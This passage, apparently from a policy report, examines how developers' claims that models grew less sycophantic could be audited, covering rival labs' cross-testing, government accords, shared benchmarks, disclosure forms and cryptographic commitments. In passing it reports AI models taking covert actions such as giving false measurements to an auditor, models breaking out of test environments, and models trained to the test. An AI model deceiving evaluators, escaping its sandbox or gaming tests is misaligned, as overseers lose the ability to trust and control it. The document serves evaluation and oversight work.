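Both companies acknowledged the limits of the exercise. OpenAI said it wasn't aiming for exact comparisons, because each company had different access to its own models and knew them better. It had tested Claude through a public API, on prompts meant to be difficult, and warned that the results did not represent behavior in real use. One set of prompts came from people who had been probing OpenAI's own models for weaknesses, which gave Claude an advantage. In one jailbreak scenario, OpenAI judged Claude on par with o3 only after accounting for the automatic grader's errors. Anthropic called the science of alignment evaluations "new and far from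 mature", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. It also said that no single team could explore all the useful test designs, according to VentureBeat.

A rival has a motive to find faults, which is useful in an auditor, but also a motive to exaggerate them. There is little sign of exaggeration here, since Anthropic rated o3 as better aligned than its own Opus 4. But neither company was checking a figure that the other had published. For Anthropic to check OpenAI's sycophancy figures, OpenAI would have to give it the prompts and the grader, and let it run them on both GPT-4o and GPT-5.

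Specialist evaluators have had deeper access, but they tend to study other risks. Apollo Research had access to GPT-5's reasoning and to a "helpful-only" version of the model that the public can't use. Apollo's 24 scenarios measured covert actions, such as giving false measurements to an auditor, and its report contains no sycophancy score. When a system card names an outside evaluator, it is therefore worth checking what that evaluator tested before treating its involvement as reassurance about sycophancy.

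Outside evaluators also revise their numbers. Apollo Research adopted a stricter definition of covert actions, which lowered the measured rate in one of its coding scenarios from 57% to 2.1%. Apollo published the change and explained its effect on the overall results. A developer that revised a sycophancy score could do the same.

### Calls for audits

Researchers at Georgetown University's law school set out what they want from developers in Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025), published on November 3. They were responding to figures that OpenAI had released a week earlier on conversations with users in distress. They objected that OpenAI had selected the metrics itself, had not described its method in detail and had made no commitment to regular updates. Several of their recommendations would help with checking a sycophancy figure:

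- independent audits, ideally conducted by government agencies and at least open to their review
- publication of internal research on how memory and long sessions affect sycophancy
- an audit of the training data for rewards for agreement or flattery
- a public commitment to release safety results, including those on sycophancy, before a rollout

They also listed questions for companies. How many independent audits have there been in the past 24 months, who conducted them, and did the company publish the results? How many outside researchers asked for access, and why did the company turn some of them down? These are good questions because a company can answer them from its files, and even an answer of "none" would be informative. Another question, about the percentage of training data that rewards flattery, is much harder to answer. Nobody labels a thumbs-up as a reward for flattery, and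 OpenAI learned what its thumbs-up data had been rewarding only after the GPT-4o update went wrong.

Georgetown Law doubts that companies will adopt such measures voluntarily, since some may conflict with how they make money. Its proposals did reach people with legal powers. On December 9, 2025, 42 Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Much of their list of measures matches Georgetown's, in places almost word for word. The signatories, listed by the Connecticut Attorney General's office, came from states led by both parties, the District of Columbia and three US territories. California, where most of the 13 companies have their headquarters, did not sign.

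The attorneys general want companies to submit their models to "independent third-party audits reviewable by state and federal regulators". They also want academics and civil society groups to be able to evaluate systems before release, without retaliation, and to publish "without prior approval from the company". Georgetown's recommendations have no equivalent of this last demand. It would help most with checking published figures, because an evaluator who needs the developer's permission to publish may never get to report an unfavorable result.

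The companies had until January 16, 2026 to confirm that they would make the changes. The letter's signatories warned that inadequate safeguards might violate their states' laws, though the letter is not a court order. They were mainly concerned with harm to users and did not ask anyone to recalculate a published reduction in sycophancy. An audit that tested only the current model could satisfy the letter's wording without checking how the model compares with its predecessor.

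### The auditors due by the end of 2026

Six companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord calls for four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board.

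The accord creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it morally binding, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

On December 3, the White House announced that the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, are to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

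The risks named in these accounts of the accord and the new deadlines are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to computer systems in unintended ways, but not sycophancy. A company and its auditor could interpret "model safety" and "alignment" to include sycophancy, but it would be unwise to count on that. Several signatories' models had recently broken out of their test environments, and an auditor with limited time will probably examine that problem first.

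Even if sycophancy were included, the auditor would assess controls, so it could confirm without recalculating any scores that OpenAI runs a sycophancy test before every launch. This would still be useful, because outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has kept the promise it made after the GPT-4o rollback to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch. An auditor could look for launches that failed the test and find out what happened next. But under the accord, the auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's board, and the announced commitments don't include publishing them.

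### Objections to audits

Privacy is a serious objection to auditing online figures. Someone who told ChatGPT about an affair did not expect an auditor to read it. A developer could instead run the auditor's grader on its own servers and hand over only the totals. This would keep the conversations inside the company, but it would also prevent outsiders from measuring the grader's errors. The auditor could estimate those errors using conversations that users have agreed to share, some of which Anthropic already collects through its feedback button. Such users aren't typical, so the error rates would be approximate but still useful.

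Auditing a single figure takes a modest amount of work. In the example above, an auditor reads 200 flagged and 2,000 unflagged responses from each model, or 4,400 in total. At two minutes each, that takes about 147 hours, roughly a month's work for one person. Having a second person read every response would double that. Delay is a bigger concern when a company is about to release a model. But unlike tests of a new model for dangerous behavior, an audit of a claim that GPT-5 is less sycophantic than GPT-4o can wait until after the launch, provided that OpenAI keeps the records and the old model.

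Companies also have trade secrets to protect, including grading instructions that may also be used as a training reward. An auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement, but a broad one would let the company block unfavorable findings, which the attorneys general want to prevent. A reasonable compromise is to agree in advance on a short list of what stays secret, such as the prompts, the grader's instructions and anything about users. The auditor would be free to publish everything else, including the recalculated reduction and the grader's error rate.

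The hardest problem is independence, because under the accord each company hires its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) calls for rules for the profession, partly because careless auditors can otherwise undercut careful ones. Both writers make their living auditing technology companies and could gain from rules that exclude cheaper competitors. Their concern is still reasonable, because a company that only needs an auditor's name by December 31 has little reason to pick a demanding one.

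Some alternatives avoid this conflict of interest but bring others. Rival developers don't depend on each other's fees, but each knows the other may test its models next. Government evaluators don't need the company's business either, and OpenAI has praised the US and British institutes that test AI models. But these institutes answer to governments, and Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its sycophancy figure could let a university or a consumer group choose the auditor, pay in advance and give up any right to approve the result.

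## Shared test sets and reporting rules

An audit checks one company's figure at a time. If every developer's models were tested for sycophancy with the same prompts, outsiders could compare companies as well as releases, and no company would choose its own prompts. Where developers keep using private tests, a common reporting form would at least show readers what those developers have left out.

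### Three designs for a shared test

| | Fully public | Secret, held by a third party | Renewed, with a fixed core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Usually academics | The third party or its suppliers | The organizer, with new prompts each round |
| Who runs it | Anyone, including the developer | The third party | The organizer |
| Who grades it | Anyone, with the published answer key or grader | The third party | The organizer, though outsiders can regrade retired prompts |
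| Resistance to training on the test | Weak | Strong at first, weaker with use | Strong for new prompts, weaker for the core |
| Comparability over time | Good until models have learned the test | Good while the prompts and grader stay the same | Depends on the size and secrecy of the core |

*SycoBench-600* (2026) is an example of the fully public design. It has 600 multiple-choice items and puts pressure on the model by expressing doubt, appealing to authority or suggesting a wrong answer. It also checks whether the model accepts correct suggestions, so a model can't do well just by never changing its answer. The researchers tested seven assistants and released the raw logs and the code that regenerates every table.

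Developers can train on a public test, deliberately or by accident. Cruz and Aji (2026) note in *LLM Olympiad* that some models were up to 13% less accurate on new problems that researchers wrote to match GSM8k, a popular test of grade-school math. A sycophancy test may be even easier to learn, because the model doesn't have to memorize any answers. SycoBench-600 uses only three fixed wordings for its pressure prompts. A model could learn to recheck its answer whenever it sees one of them, and still give in to users who phrase their doubts differently.

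But outsiders can find and fix the flaws in a public test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* did this for SycEval. Cruz and Aji describe a corrected version of GSM8k on which Llama 405B made eight times as many errors as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the two models had made the same number on the original.

MLCommons, an organization that develops AI benchmarks, keeps half of its AILuminate safety test secret. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, outside suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons split them into a public practice test and a hidden official test, each with 12,000 prompts per language. Developers can therefore see what kind of prompts to expect without seeing the official ones. Specialized models grade the responses. The test covers twelve types of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, but not sycophancy.

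A test set is harder to keep secret when the model runs on its developer's own servers, because every test sends the prompts there. The test's owner has to trust the developer not to keep them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the prompts are any good, so they have to trust the owner.

Cruz and Aji propose keeping the prompts secret only until the test is over. Developers would first submit a fixed version of their model. The organizers would run every model under the same rules, then publish the prompts and grading code. This would work well for a single comparison of an old model with a new one. But next year's models would need new prompts, so their scores wouldn't be directly comparable with this year's.

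Replacing only some of the prompts would help. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Cheng, Wohnig and colleagues, 2025) proposes a platform called PeerBench, for which a network of contributors would write secret prompts. In each round, the platform would permanently retire a fixed share of the prompts from scoring and release them for inspection. The paper also proposes adjusting scores statistically to keep rounds comparable. Keeping a core of prompts unchanged would make this easier, much as carrying old prompts over into a new test helps a single developer compare results.

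A fixed core of prompts can also reveal training on the test. Suppose 300 prompts stay the same and 700 are new each year, and older models have always scored about the same on both parts. If a new model flatters users on 4% of the core prompts and 12% of the new ones, either this year's new prompts are harder or the model was trained on the core prompts. The organizer can find out which by testing an older model on the new prompts. If that model scores as it did in earlier years, the new prompts aren't harder, and the new model's score on the core is suspect.

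For sycophancy, this is probably the best of the three designs, but someone has to keep paying for new prompts. LiveBench, a general test that replaces questions monthly, depends on a single research team. The existing shared tests of sycophancy all seem to be public, and researchers usually decide which models to test. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), for instance, tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Developers have sometimes run public tests themselves, as xAI did for Grok and Anthropic did with Petri, but they chose different tests.

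### Would a shared test narrow the definition?

The behaviors that are easiest to grade could dominate a shared test, as they already dominate the research. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers. Of these, 44 covered open agreement with a user's factual or logical errors, 12 covered open praise of the user's abilities, character or work, and only one covered subtler deference, such as lowering the standard for a particular user.

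The choice of which behavior to test can reverse a ranking. SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic of the three models it tested. ELEPHANT, which tests social sycophancy, ranked Gemini as the least sycophantic. If the industry had adopted only one of these tests, Google would have looked much better under ELEPHANT than under SycEval.

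Asking experts to define sycophancy would help only if enough of them were asked. Ye and colleagues had 106 researchers rate 24 behaviors on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The researchers disagreed so much that one person's ratings had a reliability of only 0.18, where 1 is perfect. The average of all 106 had a reliability of 0.96. By the standard formula, the average of ten experts' ratings would reach about 0.7. The experts clearly counted unwarranted praise as sycophancy (1.74 on average) but were close to neutral on deference shown only through tone or by avoiding criticism (0.21).

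A shared test should therefore report each behavior separately and could make the contested ones optional. Its designers would also have to check that each part measures sycophancy. *Syco-bench* acknowledges that the weak correlations among its four tests may mean that some of them don't fit the concept well.

Training to the test is harder to deal with than memorization. If a public ranking affects sales, companies will train their models to climb it. New prompts will reveal whether a model has memorized old ones, but not whether its developer focused on the tested behaviors and neglected others. Cruz and Aji propose keeping even the types of task secret until the test begins. A sycophancy test could do this in part by adding one unannounced behavior each year.

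A shared test also wouldn't settle whether a model complies with the law. A California bill, SB 1119, defines excessive sycophancy by whether it is likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". Existing benchmarks grade what a model writes and don't measure its effect on the user.

### Two proposals for standard disclosure

Developers would probably keep publishing figures from private tests even if a shared test existed. Two separate proposals, EvalCards and Evaluation Cards, would standardize how developers report results.

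Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, propose a short summary for each model with these fields:

- the languages and the types of input and output tested
- the benchmark, metric, score and prompting method for each capability or safety test
- any outside risk assessment, with the evaluator's name, the result and a link
- footnotes for further details

The researchers also want developers to name a team that handles challenges to published results and to set deadlines for its responses. Their proposal draws on a review of 68 papers about reporting problems, but they did not survey developers' reports on a large scale. They filled in cards for three models from public documents. They found no safety results for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 or Qwen3-4B-Base, and they couldn't establish the metric for any of the 13 capability scores they found for Gemini. The developers of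 OLMo 2, an open model, reported safety as one average over six datasets, which could hide a poor result on any of them.

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents software that fills in most of the form automatically from public sources. The 28 fields cover what a benchmark measures, how it works, its limitations and who reported each score. The database can also record the metric's unit, whether lower scores are better, the margin of error and the model's settings. The software flags missing settings, thin documentation, results from only one source and scores that disagree.

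The researchers applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, which makes it by far the larger survey of current practice:

- 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.
- In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model and benchmark. On average, the developers' reports filled in 0.0% of these settings and the outsiders' 16.6%.
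- Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. For GPT-5, scores on the math test MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

The 96.5% figure sounds worse than it is. For most tests, the basic settings are only the temperature and the maximum response length, and some developers don't let users set the temperature. The software may also miss details that a developer published somewhere else. A developer could also fill in every field for a bad test, making it look better than it is. Ghosh and colleagues warn about this and don't give overall grades.

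### A disclosure form for GPT-5's sycophancy figures

Neither proposal quite fits a private sycophancy test. The EvalCards format has no column for the grader or the number of prompts, and Evaluation Cards mostly describes public benchmarks. The form below combines fields from both with a few that matter for sycophancy. It is applied to the system card that OpenAI published before either proposal existed.

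| Field | In the GPT-5 card? | What the card gives |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and their direction | Yes | 0.145, 0.052 and 0.040, lower is better |
| Offline or online | Yes | Both, with definitions |
| Models and versions | Partly | Model names, but no date for GPT-4o |
| Source of the prompts | Partly | They resemble production traffic and could draw out a bad response |
| Overlap with training | Partly | A sycophancy score served as a training reward, but the card doesn't say whether the test used the same grader or prompts |
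| Online method | Partly | Early A/B tests and a random sample of responses, without the sample size, dates or starting rate |
| Definition of sycophancy | No | |
| Unit of the score | No | |
| Number of prompts | No | |
| Model settings and system prompt | No | |
| Grader and its instructions | No | |
| Grader's error rate | No | |
| Margin of error | No | |
| Check for overcorrection | No | |
| Number of sycophancy tests run | No | |

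OpenAI supplied two of the 15 fields, supplied four in part and left nine blank. It could have filled in nearly all of the blanks without revealing a prompt. With invented details, the missing information for gpt-5-main could read:

> We counted a response as sycophantic if it endorsed a false claim or praised work more than it deserved. The rate was 5.2% on 800 prompts (95% range: about 4% to 7%), with default settings and no system prompt. o3 graded the responses using the instructions in the appendix. In a check against human ratings, it missed 15% of sycophantic responses and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. The model contradicted 3% of users who were right, compared with 2% for GPT-4o. We ran one other sycophancy test, also reported in the appendix.

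Readers would have to trust the last sentence, because a developer that ran ten tests and published the best could still write that it ran two.

### Selective reporting

Cruz and Aji cite research finding that companies tested up to 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, before releasing one. If a developer tested 27 versions on 200 sycophancy prompts, and every version had the same true sycophancy rate as the previous model, 10%, the best would typically score about 6% by luck. The developer could then report a 40% reduction although nothing had improved.

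The usual remedy in science is preregistration, in which researchers state publicly what they will test and how before they see any results. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to a preregistration, but Ghosh and colleagues found it empty for every benchmark.

### How a cryptographic commitment works

A developer that wants to keep its prompts secret can't publish a full plan, but it can publish a cryptographic commitment. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarks, compares this to a locked box that its owner can open later. For a sycophancy test, it would work like this:

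1. The developer fixes the prompts, the grader and its instructions, the model settings and the scoring rule, and saves them in files.
2. It adds a long random string, called a salt, to the files and computes a hash of the result. Without the salt, someone who guessed the contents could confirm the guess by computing the same hash.
3. It publishes the hash somewhere that records the date independently, such as with an outside registry.
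4. It runs the test on both models and publishes the scores.
5. Later, it gives the files and the salt to an auditor, who recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes the two properties that make this work. The commitment is hiding, meaning the hash reveals nothing about the files, and binding, meaning the developer can't feasibly produce different files that match the same hash.

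If the hashes match, the auditor knows that the developer didn't alter the test after publishing the hash, for example by dropping prompts the model did badly on or loosening the definition of flattery once it saw the scores. To confirm that these files produced the published scores, the auditor still has to rerun the test or check the saved responses.

The hash will match even if the developer trained the new model on the same prompts, or tried ten tests in private and committed to the one that made the model look best. Publishing the hash before the new model exists would prevent the developer from choosing the test by that model's score, but it would also give the developer months to train on the prompts. It would be safer for an outside body to write the prompts and commit to them after the developer has finalized the version to be tested.

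A developer may also be unwilling to show an auditor every prompt. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes NoCherry, a protocol for revealing a random sample. The developer commits to each prompt separately and registers the hashes with several independent servers. Within seconds, a public network issues an unpredictable random number, which determines the prompts the developer has to reveal.

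If the developer reveals 100 of 1,000 prompts and 50 are faulty, the sample will contain at least one faulty prompt more than 99% of the time. With 10 faulty prompts the chance is about 65%, and with only one it is 10%. A sample will therefore usually expose a test with many faulty prompts, but it can easily miss a few. It also can't show whether the developer left prompts out before committing.

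The developer could cheat by registering the same prompts several times and showing only the most favorable sample. With 10 faulty prompts, making five attempts instead of one would raise the developer's chance of escaping detection from 35% to 88%. To prevent this, the developer and the auditor agree on a name for the commitment in advance, and each honest server accepts only one commitment under that name.

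The same rule could limit selective reporting. If OpenAI and an auditor agreed on a name for the sycophancy test of its next flagship model, OpenAI could register only one test under it. The auditor would notice if OpenAI never published the result. But OpenAI could still try out other tests before registering one, and the auditor could learn of this only from OpenAI's internal records.
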